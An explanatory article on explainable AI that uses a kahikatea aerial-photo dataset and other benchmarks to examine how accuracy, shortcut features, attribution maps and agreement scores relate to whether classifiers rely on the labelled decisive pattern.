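# Model Accuracy and Whether Models Rely on the True Decisive Features

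## What accuracy, reliance and attribution each measure

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories. Developers mostly judge it by its accuracy, the share of unseen test inputs it classifies correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure which features the model relies on, so researchers have built explanation methods, which score each feature of an input (such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a review) to estimate how much it influenced the prediction. These scores form an attribution map. For some tasks, people know which part of the input should decide the answer because they marked it by hand or put it there themselves, and they can compare the map with that part. It is natural to expect a more accurate model to rely more on that part and its maps to show this.

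### Kahikatea from the air

The kahikatea is a protected conifer that grows wild only in New Zealand, and regional councils want to catalogue it from aerial photographs. In *Showcasing the TAIAO Project*, Lim, Bifet and colleagues (2022) describe how one collection of such photographs was made. Flights in June 2016 and March 2017 produced about 80,000 images from heights of 200 to 400 metres. Tree species are hard to tell apart from that height, so the team took approximate kahikatea locations from a national land-cover database and matched them to the photographs' GPS tags. They then sorted the images by eye, according to whether they showed kahikatea, and outlined the trees by hand. They counted 232 photographs with kahikatea and 287 without.

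In 2021 Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, trained seven neural networks on these photographs (534 by their count). They print one photograph that all seven networks correctly flag as containing kahikatea, and beside it the attribution map for each network. The maps differ. Jia and colleagues argue that four of them follow the outlined trees more closely than the other three, and are more reasonable for that. It is easy to go a step further and conclude that four networks recognise kahikatea while three got the right answer from something else in the picture. Maybe so. But the conclusion runs together four sets of pixels that need not coincide:

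- the labelled pattern, which is whatever lies inside the experts' outline;
- the informative features, whose values help to predict the answer across the whole collection, whether or not any model uses them;
- the features the model relies on, meaning those whose change would change its output;
- the features the attribution map highlights.

Experts determine the labelled pattern when they draw it. The way the photographs were collected determines which features are informative, and training determines which features the model relies on. The attribution map depends on all of this and on the choice of explanation method. The usual terms don't help distinguish these things. The download page for the photographs, the University of Waikato's *Kahikatea dataset with human-annotated true explanations for positive examples* (2021), calls the outlines "true explanations". An outline can accurately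 record where a tree stands, but it can't be the true explanation of a prediction by a network that had not yet been trained when the expert drew it.

The parts of a photograph that an expert outlines can differ from the parts that predict the answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that most of the kahikatea photographs came from the June flights, in the New Zealand winter, and most of the others from the March flights, at the end of summer. The colour of the pasture would then predict the answer, though no expert would outline a field. Conversely, the outline includes plenty of plain green canopy that could belong to many kinds of tree and is almost useless on its own.

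Suppose 50 of 100 photographs contain kahikatea, and the pasture is bright green in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50. A model that responds only to pasture colour would get 90 of the 100 right, and its answers would stay the same if someone painted out every tree. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the available data but is not the labelled pattern. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of bark, tests its attribution maps because photographs that are uncropped and clustered by site can make a classifier accurate for reasons that no longer hold at other sites.

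A model does not necessarily use every informative cue. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre, where the cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its images. Since more of the centre's patients have cancer, the timestamp predicts cancer. A model might use the stamp, or it might rely only on the medical signs a doctor would use, and we can't tell which from the data alone. A model can also rely on a feature that is uninformative by itself. A strip of road has nothing to do with kahikatea, but its brightness could indicate how hazy the day was, which would let a model correct the colour of the trees. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

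### Accuracy and AUROC

Most classifiers give each photograph a score, which must be converted to a yes or no before accuracy can be calculated. Scores above a chosen threshold, often 0.5, count as a yes. Lowering the threshold identifies more of the photographs that contain kahikatea (a higher true positive rate) but also wrongly labels more of those that don't (a higher false positive rate). The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with kahikatea gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

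The two measures can disagree badly. On the collection as Lim and colleagues count it, a program that always answers no is right for 287 of 519 photographs, an accuracy of 55%, with an AUROC of 0.5. Now take a network that gives every kahikatea photograph a score of 0.4 and every other photograph 0.3. Its ranking is flawless, so its AUROC is 1, but with the threshold at 0.5 it also answers no every time and its accuracy is the same 55%. (Some studies, that of Jia and colleagues among them, also compute an area of this kind over the pixels of an attribution map, as a score for how well the map matches an outline. That is a different quantity under nearly the same name.)

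Neither accuracy nor AUROC measures which features a model relies on, because both are calculated from the model's outputs and the right answers, without using the pixels. The invented pasture model has an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90, and a model that responds only to trees and makes the same number of mistakes would have the same figures. A different test set can distinguish them. On photographs from a dry March, with no green pasture, the pasture model answers no to everything, so its accuracy falls to 50% if half the photographs contain kahikatea. A quoted accuracy therefore applies to a model on a particular set of test inputs, and if the test photographs came from the same flights as the training photographs, a shortcut works on both sets.

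### Testing reliance directly

Reliance is the causal effect of one part of the input on the model's output, measured by changing that part while holding the rest fixed. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used an early version of this test on images, covering parts of a photograph and recording how the classifier's output changed. Zhou and colleagues note that when researchers already suspect a particular cue, they can test for reliance on it by comparing the model's outputs on pairs of images with and without it.

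Removing a cue from an image to test whether a model relies on it can give misleading results. A photograph with a grey square in place of a tree is unlike anything in the training set, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) warn in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that this alone may lower the score. Zhou and colleagues describe the opposite error, which occurs when a model answers yes if it finds either of two cues and a photograph contains both. If the tester paints out the trees, the green pasture still triggers a yes, and the tester wrongly concludes that the trees played no part. Testers also can't list in advance every cue worth testing, which is much of the reason for attribution maps. These maps assign a score to every pixel, so nobody has to choose which cues to test.

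### How the common methods produce a map

Gradient saliency is the simplest of the common methods. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, and the size of each derivative sets the brightness of that pixel in the saliency map.

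Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the photograph with a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image. It averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images to get the pixel's score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two images, a property called completeness.

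*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of the same name for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small pattern detectors across an image to produce feature maps of where each pattern occurs. The method weights each feature map from the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells for some well-known networks), and software stretches it to the size of the photograph. The seven kahikatea maps come from Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that multiplies the coarse map by a finer gradient-based one.

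Shapley-value methods use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes starting with every feature unknown, revealing the features one at a time, and recording how much each one changes the expected prediction. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. Because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, in practice the software approximates the scores, often by assuming that the features vary independently.

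A small example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that an attribution map can miss a feature the model relies on. Suppose a model with one input computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and gradient saliency gives x no credit, although x is the only thing the model uses. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second, so its average is one half, which is then multiplied by the distance of 2. A kahikatea network's confidence could level off in the same way when an image shows a large stand of trees, so that slightly changing any one pixel makes no difference.

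Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a baseline, and the choice can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. The features could be, for example, the shape and colour of a tree's crown. If both are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If shape is 1 in the baseline and colour is 0, colour gets all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions are correct for the comparisons their baselines define. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they caution against reading most attribution maps as causal effects.

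For Shapley values, the corresponding choice is what to put in place of a feature that is still unknown, and it affects whether the scores reflect the model's reliance on a feature or the information the feature carries. Suppose a model outputs 1 if trees are present and 0 if not, and green pasture appears in exactly the photographs with trees, which are half the collection. Before any feature is known, the expected output is 0.5. One option is to fill in unknown features with random draws from the collection, regardless of what is already known. Revealing the trees then raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 in either order, and revealing the pasture never changes it, so trees score 0.5 and pasture scores 0. The other option is to fill in what is likely given the features already known. Revealing the pasture first then raises the expected output to 1, since trees always come with it, and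 revealing the trees adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, trees and pasture score 0.25 each, so half the credit goes to a feature that the model doesn't use.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and argue that the right choice depends on the application. Questions about reliance require being true to the model. The distinction still matters in current work such as *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance from the data and predictions without access to the model, and so can only aim to be true to the data.

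A map can also highlight something that is neither informative nor useful to the model. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) identifies a widespread assumption in the field that whatever a map marks as important must carry information about the answer, and proposes alternatives. The highlighted feature may simply be new to the model, or it may have sharp edges, as a farm road crossing a photograph does.

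### Agreement and faithfulness

Agreement is how closely an attribution map matches the labelled pattern, on some stated score. Faithfulness is how closely the map matches what the model really relies on, whatever the label. With a network that relies either on trees or on pasture, and a map that highlights one or the other, the combinations are these:

| | Map highlights the trees | Map highlights the pasture |
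|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the trees | high agreement, faithful | low agreement, unfaithful |
| Network relies on the pasture | high agreement, unfaithful | low agreement, faithful |

A faithful map of the pasture network gets a poor agreement score even though it exposes a model that is right for the wrong reason, which is what people want such maps for. The dangerous combination is an unfaithful map of the same network, because it matches the experts' outline and reassures everyone, and the council ends up with a model that detects pasture. The agreement score can't distinguish a faithful map from an unfaithful one in either column.

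Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify their attribution method because every empirical test they could think of could not separate the faults of the model, the faults of the method and the side effects of altering the input. They also doubted that a box drawn around an object is the right standard for judging attributions, because the surroundings may legitimately provide some evidence, such as a leaf in a picture of a butterfly.

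Language model researchers use a separate term, plausibility, for how convincing an explanation is to people. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) treats a match with the words that human annotators marked as a measure of plausibility, and faithfulness as another dimension. Zhou and colleagues say the same of alignment with human judgment in general. The distinction goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts two of their points, that an explanation can have either property without the other and that faithfulness comes in degrees. Faithfulness is also hard to measure because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary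 with the task and the model. An explanation's agreement with human annotations is good evidence of faithfulness only when someone knows from another source that the model relies on the labelled pattern.

Jia and colleagues expected agreement to rise with accuracy, because a model tends to be accurate when it decides on reasonable evidence. That is plausible, but a rise in agreement could have more than one cause. The more accurate networks might rely more on the trees, or they might rely on them no more than the others do and merely be easier for the explanation method to describe. If agreement does not rise, the reason may be that the networks reach high accuracy by using a shortcut and the maps correctly show this.

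Whether a model must be accurate before its explanations deserve trust depends largely on what the explanations are for. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate predictive accuracy, how well the model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, how well the explanation captures what the model learned. They hold that information from a poorly fitting model is unlikely to be accurate, though it may still be useful if someone checks it by other means, such as a further experiment. An ecologist who hopes to learn from the maps what distinguishes kahikatea from other trees needs a model that has learned the difference, while an engineer investigating why a network keeps failing needs maps that accurately show what the network learned, even if its predictions are poor.

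## How the decisive pattern is labelled and how agreement is scored

To test whether agreement rises with accuracy, researchers must mark the decisive features and choose a formula that turns an attribution map into one number. They mark the features by planting a pattern in artificial data, altering real data so that one known feature has to matter, or asking people. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate two meanings of "ground truth": the features responsible for the right answer in the process that generated the data, and the features that influence a model's prediction. Most labels mark features only in the first sense and don't show which ones a model uses.

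### Planting a pattern in artificial data

When experimenters plant the decisive pattern themselves, they know exactly where it is. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, in noisy grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. In most versions of the task, an image is a weighted sum, α × shape + (1 − α) × background, where α sets how clearly the shape stands out. In the easiest version, one class has a T near the top left corner and the other has an L near the bottom right. Another version moves and rotates the shapes at random. A third version puts both shapes in every image and either adds each one to the background or subtracts it. The class then depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign, so one shape alone is not enough to determine it.

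In the T-or-L task, an empty top left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right, so Clark and colleagues label both places in every image. They leave suppressors out of the label, though they deliberately create many of them. One of their three backgrounds is blurred noise, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a model can use the pixels beside a shape to cancel the noise underneath it. Under this labelling, a map should not highlight these suppressors, even if the model uses them.

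*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-rendered scenes of 3 to 10 coloured solids on a plain grey surface, each paired with questions. The label marks the decisive objects, which depend on the question. It covers one object if the question asks about that object's material, and can cover several if the question asks for a count or a comparison. For time series, the software in Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) adds a pattern to a background signal within a chosen window and records the window as the label. In one example, each series has 100 time steps, and the pattern is a single bump in one class and a burst of oscillation in the other. Each pattern lasts 30 steps and starts at a random point.

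A planted label shows where the experimenters put the information, but not whether a model found it there. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object to synthetic tests for this reason in *TIMING*. The usual reply is that an accurate model has probably learned the planted pattern if nothing else separates the classes. Baer points out that this reply fails if the generating process accidentally creates another difference between the classes.

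Class information can easily end up outside the labelled window by accident. Suppose the software rescales every series to an average of zero. A bump raises the average of its series, while an oscillation barely changes it. After rescaling, the background of every bump series sits slightly below zero, so a model could tell the classes apart from the background alone.

### Altering real data

Zhou and colleagues start from natural photographs, but they destroy the value of the original cues and add one of their own. Their image experiments use pairs of bird species, and the procedure goes like this:

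1. Reassign the labels. Each photograph keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. At r = 0.5 the new label is a coin toss, and nothing in the original photograph predicts it.
2. Alter the photographs according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive photograph and leaving the negative ones alone. The other alterations blur the edges of the picture, darken its centre, shift the colours in a stripe or add noise to a stripe.
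3. Label every pixel that any of the possible alterations could change. Zhou and colleagues call this the joint effective region.
4. Train a model on the altered photographs and compare its test accuracy with p* = max(r, 1 − r), the highest accuracy it could expect to reach without the alteration.

At r = 0.5 that ceiling is 50%. A model could exceed it by luck on a finite test set, but this is very unlikely to explain high accuracy. Each pair of species has 200 test photographs, and under the binomial distribution a model that guesses would get 190 or more (95%) right less than once in 10^40 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models in this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Those 70 models must have relied on something inside the labelled region, a conclusion that a planted pattern or a human outline could not establish on its own.

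Above r = 0.5, the original cue still partly predicts the class, so the label becomes a range of acceptable credit. Zhou and colleagues divide the credit by Shapley values, this time applied to accuracy. For example, when r = 0.8 and the model has perfect accuracy, accuracy is 0.5 with no features available, 1 with the watermark (whether or not the bird is also available), and at most 0.8 with the bird alone. Averaged over the two possible orders, the watermark adds at least (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 and the bird at most (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. The watermark should therefore get at least 70% of the credit, so maps that give it 75% or 95% are both acceptable.

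These precautions respond to earlier benchmarks whose supposed ground truth a model could bypass. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal. They found that a model could be accurate using the background alone, and concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same pictures and found that it could be highly accurate using the animal alone, the background alone, or both together. The benchmark could therefore have marked a correct map wrong for highlighting the dog. They make a similar criticism of a 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim, which is built on the assumption that a model classifying backgrounds should give weight to an object correlated with the label, although the background alone predicts the label perfectly.

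A subtler loophole is that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole. Another arises when positive photographs have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom. A model could check only the top edge and answer no whenever the watermark is missing there. On a negative photograph, the correct map would then highlight the empty top edge, which would be scored as a mistake if the label were drawn around the bottom watermark. The joint effective region avoids this problem because it covers both edges.

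It still doesn't show which pixels within the region a model uses. The region for a watermark is the whole rectangle where the text might appear, which can be large.

### Asking people

Human labels can be boxes around objects, outlines, clicks on the parts that matter (the source of the ClickMe maps), or, for text, rationales, which are the words an annotator considers sufficient to justify the answer. Sarpong and Commey count boxes and rationales among the annotations that can be compared directly with an attribution. Researchers often take labels from existing data instead of collecting new annotations. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan reused the boxes supplied with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they derived a mouth region from the two mouth points recorded for each face. For handwritten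 digits, they used every pixel of the white digit.

Like the kahikatea outlines, these labels show only what people consider relevant. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a text classifier that is accurate because it relies on quirks of grammar that no annotator would mark. Arras and colleagues, like Sundararajan and colleagues, have doubts about scoring maps against objects in ordinary photographs, because a classifier may also use the surroundings. Boxes also include background. The corners of a box around a horse are mostly grass, so a map that highlights the grass can count as a success.

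### Removing parts to see what a model does

It is also possible to get a label from the model itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, each made of a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. The experimenter removes one part, fills in the background it was hiding and records

g = f(x) − f(x without the part),

the resulting fall in the model's output. The training images include birds with missing parts, so an incomplete bird is nothing new to the model. This is a measurement of reliance, and a map that matches it is faithful on that measure, whatever an ornithologist might say about the bird.

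The method doesn't require an accurate model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also turned the birds' silhouettes into time series, on which their classifier did rather badly, with an F1 score of 0.63 (F1 combines the share of a class's members that the classifier identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct). They argue that the labels are still valid because each one records what that particular model does. This seems right, except that the method assigns no importance to a removed part when another part can replace it, as with the trees and the green pasture.

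### From a map to a number

Take an input with ten features, three of them labelled. Here are the scores from some explanation method, in descending order:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Labelled | yes | | yes | | | | | | | yes |

The method has found two of the labelled features and ranked the other one last. (Many methods produce negative scores, so researchers often take absolute values before scoring to stop positive and negative scores from cancelling out.) Let P be the set of labelled features, k the number of features in P, and D the total number of features, so that k = 3 and D = 10.

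The share of attribution mass is the sum of the scores in P divided by the sum of all scores. The ten scores add up to 1, so the share is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.51. Arras and colleagues call this measure relevance mass accuracy, Clark and colleagues call it importance mass accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues call it attribution percentage. A map can score 1 without covering the whole pattern, as long as no attribution falls outside it. This is deliberate, because a classifier might need only part of an object.

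The top-k share is the number of labelled features among the k highest-scoring features, divided by k. If two of the top three are labelled, the share is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Some methods return a set of features instead of a score for each, and the size of that set needn't be k. For a selected set F and the set of labelled features P, Zhou and colleagues report precision, |F ∩ P| / |F|, and recall, |F ∩ P| / |P|. A method could get perfect recall by selecting every feature, so recall isn't useful without precision.

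The area under the ROC curve over features is a classifier's AUROC with features in place of photographs, so it compares every labelled feature with every unlabelled one:

AUC = (pairs in which the labelled feature scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (k × (D − k)).

There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The labelled feature at 0.30 has the higher score in all seven of its pairs, the one at 0.20 in six, and the one at 0.01 in none, so the AUC is 13/21 = 0.62.

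Average precision goes down the ranking and notes, at each labelled feature, what share of the features so far carry a label:

AP = (1/k) × the sum, over labelled features, of (labelled features so far / rank).

The labelled features have ranks 1, 3 and 10, so the terms are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and their average is 0.66. Average precision depends much more than AUC on the top of the ranking, and the two scores can differ greatly when the pattern is small. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 100 of them in the pattern, and a map ranks 400 background pixels above the entire pattern and the rest below it. The AUC is 0.96, but the average precision is only 0.11 and the top-100 share is zero.

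The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring feature. A map scores 1 (a hit) if that feature is labelled and 0 if it isn't, and researchers average the scores over many inputs. The example map scores 1, as a perfect map would, even though it ranked a labelled feature last. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the game to test whether, in a crowded photograph, a map made for one category of object points at an object of that category. Details vary between studies. For example, *There and Back Again* (2020) counts a hit if the map's highest point falls within 15 pixels of the object, and averages within each category before averaging across categories.

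Intersection over union (IoU) needs a cut-off because it compares two sets. If S is the set of features above the cut-off, IoU = |S ∩ P| / |S ∪ P|. Bang and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5 for Grad-CAM maps and one standard deviation above the mean for gradient saliency. In the example, cutting at half the highest score keeps the top three features. Two of those are in P and the union has four members, so the IoU is 0.50. The other rule gives a cut-off just above 0.20, which excludes the labelled feature at 0.20 and halves the IoU to 1/4 = 0.25, even though the map is the same. IoU also drops when a map covers only part of the pattern, even if the model uses only that part.

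Apart from the 15-pixel allowance, none of these scores depends on how far a misplaced highlight is from the pattern. Clark and colleagues therefore add a score based on the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to rearrange the map's scores to match the pattern, where work is the amount moved times the distance. They divide this by the largest distance between any two pixels and subtract the result from 1, so a near miss lowers the score only slightly. However, a useless map can also score fairly well. For ten features in a row with only the first labelled, a map that spreads its scores evenly gets 0.5, although only a tenth of its total is on the labelled feature.

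Some human labels are themselves graded. When many people click on a photograph, each pixel gets a human score, and researchers can compare two rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (D × (D² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a feature's rank in the attribution map and its rank in the human map, and there are no ties. People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so it is common to divide ρ by the average correlation between people. If a model's maps correlate with human maps at 0.3, and people correlate with each other at 0.6, the corrected score is 0.5. This makes tasks comparable, but the corrected figure shouldn't appear alone. A correlation of 0.15 becomes an impressive 0.75 if people agree with each other at only 0.2.

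### What a map scores by chance

To interpret an agreement score, we need to know what an uninformative map would score. We can find this by shuffling the ten example scores among the ten features and averaging the agreement score over all possible shuffles.

| Measure | Example map | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution mass | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Top-3 share | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| AUC over features | 0.62 | 0.50 |
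| Average precision | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Pointing game | 1 | 0.30 |
| IoU, cut at half the highest score | 0.50 | 0.20 |

For mass, top-k share and the pointing game, the chance baseline is k/D, the fraction of features with a label. The baseline for AUC is always 0.5. For average precision, it approaches k/D when there are thousands of features but is well above k/D when there are only ten. Scores on single inputs are very noisy. One shuffle in three reaches an AUC at least as high as the example's 0.62, so the example is no evidence that the method works, although an average of 0.62 over a thousand inputs would be.

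The size of the labelled pattern also affects scores in real benchmarks. In the T-or-L images of Clark and colleagues, the two labelled places take up 512 of 4,096 pixels before smoothing, or 12.5%. The moving shapes take up 64 pixels, or 1.6%. A random map therefore has about eight times as much mass on the pattern in the T-or-L task, so raw mass scores are not comparable between the two tasks.

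In 2021, Zhou and colleagues compared five methods on models that had to rely on the altered region of an image. The best method, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), put 69% of its mass there on average, though they had expected nearly 100%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%, and SHAP got about halfway from chance to perfect. In a text experiment, they gave beer reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, and trained a network that reached over 97% accuracy. They then examined its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review. Articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Baer's software can adjust both AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve for the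 share of labelled time steps.

A random map is a weak baseline, especially for photographs, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% in the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC photographs, where the labels are boxes. A method that scores 75% on these photographs is far above a random map but only slightly better than pointing at the centre, which ignores both the photograph and the model. On COCO, which has busier scenes and labels that follow the objects' outlines more closely, pointing at the centre scores 27.7%. For scores that use the whole map, the equivalent baseline is a bright blob in the centre.

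The problem persists with current methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image networks. Grad-CAM and a close relative had the highest pointing-game scores against boxes on convolutional networks and on most of the newer transformer networks. After measuring the methods against pixel-level masks, Nishankar and colleagues concluded that this lead was largely due to saturation, meaning the box test is so easy that it doesn't separate good maps from mediocre ones.

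### Explanation methods against edge filters

Clark and colleagues included four baselines that don't use the model: random numbers, the raw brightness of the image, and two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), which respond wherever brightness changes sharply. They compared 16 explanation methods with these baselines on three kinds of classifier: a linear model, a multilayer perceptron (a plain network with no built-in information about image layout), and a convolutional network.

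The methods did not do well. The baselines matched or beat various methods on some tasks, and no method was best throughout. For moving shapes on blurred noise, the Laplace filter had the best earth mover's score for the perceptron and nearly the best for the convolutional network. It also beat almost every method when both shapes appeared together on blurred noise. Most methods scored lower on blurred noise than on plain noise, as Clark and colleagues had predicted from the suppressors.

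Clark and colleagues treat the moving-shape results with caution, because they had to make those shapes very visible before the classifiers could learn the task. On blurred noise they set α to 0.375, compared with 0.02 for the T-or-L task. A conspicuous shape on a smooth background has the only sharp edges in the picture, so an edge-detection filter finds it easily. The perceptron may also have relied on the background to cancel noise, in which case a faithful map would highlight the background and score lower than the filter. The result therefore doesn't prove that the methods misdescribed the models. But a filter with no access to the model can score as well or better on images like these, so a good agreement score on them is no evidence that a method has detected anything about the model.

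They also found that, with moving shapes on blurred noise, the perceptron classified 99.5% of test images correctly and the convolutional network 100%. The convolutional network's maps nevertheless agreed much better with the shapes, especially on the mass score. We can't tell from the scores whether the two networks used different pixels or the explanation methods simply suited one of them better.

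These results are from 2023 and come from small networks, but later work hasn't overturned them. In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used methods on silhouettes, tables and time series against labels taken from the models' own behaviour, and again found significant limitations.

### Inputs with several valid patterns

A single label for the decisive region may not be enough. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the same network to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, and all three reached 92% or 93% accuracy. They scored the networks' Grad-CAM maps with the pointing game, using several labels. The three networks scored 84%, 0.2% and 39% with the mouth as the label, and 2%, 54% and 30% with the nose. A smile changes the whole face, so the area around the nose may be a reasonable place to detect one, but anyone who had labelled only the mouth would have suspected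 the second network of using a shortcut. With all the facial skin as the label, every network scored above 99%, so that label was too broad to distinguish them.

An evaluator can score each pattern separately, take the best match, or merge the patterns into one label. Merging works better for some scores than for others. Suppose an input has ten features and two interchangeable patterns of three features each, and a model uses only one of them. A faithful map divides its mass equally among those three features and gives none to the rest. The mass score against the merged label is 1, as it should be, but the IoU is only 3/6 = 0.50 and the AUC is 0.75, because both penalize the map for omitting the unused pattern. A benchmark that relies on IoU or AUC would therefore rank this model below one that uses both patterns, although both models are accurate and neither uses features outside the two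 patterns.

### Scoring only the correct predictions

Many evaluations leave out the inputs that a model gets wrong. Clark and colleagues keep only the test images that every suitable classifier got right, to compare all the maps on the same images, but Bang and colleagues average over the whole test set. A good argument for leaving out mistakes is that if a network calls a horse a cow, a map of the evidence for "cow" need not match the outline of the horse, so a low score would be little evidence about the quality of the explanation method.

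Scoring only correct predictions can hide a relationship between a model's accuracy and its agreement with the label. Suppose one model gets 95 of 100 inputs right and another gets 60, and for both models the average mass on the labelled pattern is 0.6 when the prediction is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. Over all 100 inputs, the more accurate model averages 0.58 and the other 0.44. Over the correct predictions alone, both average 0.6, so the difference disappears. Both calculations are valid, but the average over all inputs measures how often a model's map matches the pattern, while the average over correct predictions measures how well it matches when the model is right.

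Scoring only the inputs a model classified correctly can create a difference between models as well as remove one. Each model is then scored on a different set of inputs, and a weak model's set may consist mainly of easy ones, where the pattern is large or clear and almost any map would score well. Keeping only the inputs that all the models classified correctly solves this, but if one model is weak, it limits the comparison to inputs that even that model got right. Both methods also include lucky guesses. In a task with two equally common classes, a model that has learned nothing is right half the time, and its maps for those inputs count towards the average.

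## When accuracy forces a model to use the decisive pattern

Some models are so accurate that they must be using the labelled pattern, because the rest of the input doesn't contain enough information to be right that often. To make this exact, let S be the labelled pattern and R the rest of the input. A model that ignores S has only R to go on. For any given R, it does best to answer with the class y that most often accompanies that R, and it is then right with probability max P(y|R). Averaging over all inputs gives the highest accuracy possible without S:

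A(R) = E[max over y of P(y|R)].

A model whose accuracy is above A(R) must rely on S for at least some inputs. This is the only guarantee that accuracy gives about reliance, and it is useful only if you know how much R reveals about the answer.

### Accuracy with an 80% shortcut

Suppose that photographs with and without kahikatea are equally common, that the trees always determine the answer, and that the rest of the photograph contains one clue, the green pasture, which matches the answer 80% of the time. Then A(R) = 0.80. A model with 78% accuracy may be relying on the pasture alone and sometimes misreading it, but a model with 95% accuracy must be using the trees for at least some photographs.

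We can also work out how often the 95% model must depend on the trees. Its answer depends on them if different contents inside the outline could change that answer while the rest of the photograph stayed the same. Let q be the share of photographs for which this is so. The model is right at most 100% of the time on those photographs and at most 80% of the time on the others, so

accuracy ≤ q + 0.80 × (1 − q) = 0.80 + 0.20q,

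which gives q ≥ (0.95 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.75. A model can get by with exactly this much. If it goes by the trees in three quarters of the photographs and by the pasture in the rest, it is right 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 95% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Least share of inputs that depend on S, with an 80% shortcut | The same, with a 99% shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 75% | 0% |
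| 98% | 90% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 50% |

With a shortcut that matches the answer 99% of the time, 98% accuracy proves nothing about the trees.

These figures assume that the shortcut is equally reliable everywhere. Suppose instead that the rest of the photograph determines the answer in 60% of cases and is no help in the remaining 40%. The ceiling is still 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80, but a model now needs to use the trees in only 30% of photographs to reach 95%, because using them where it would otherwise guess raises its chance of being right from 50% to 100%.

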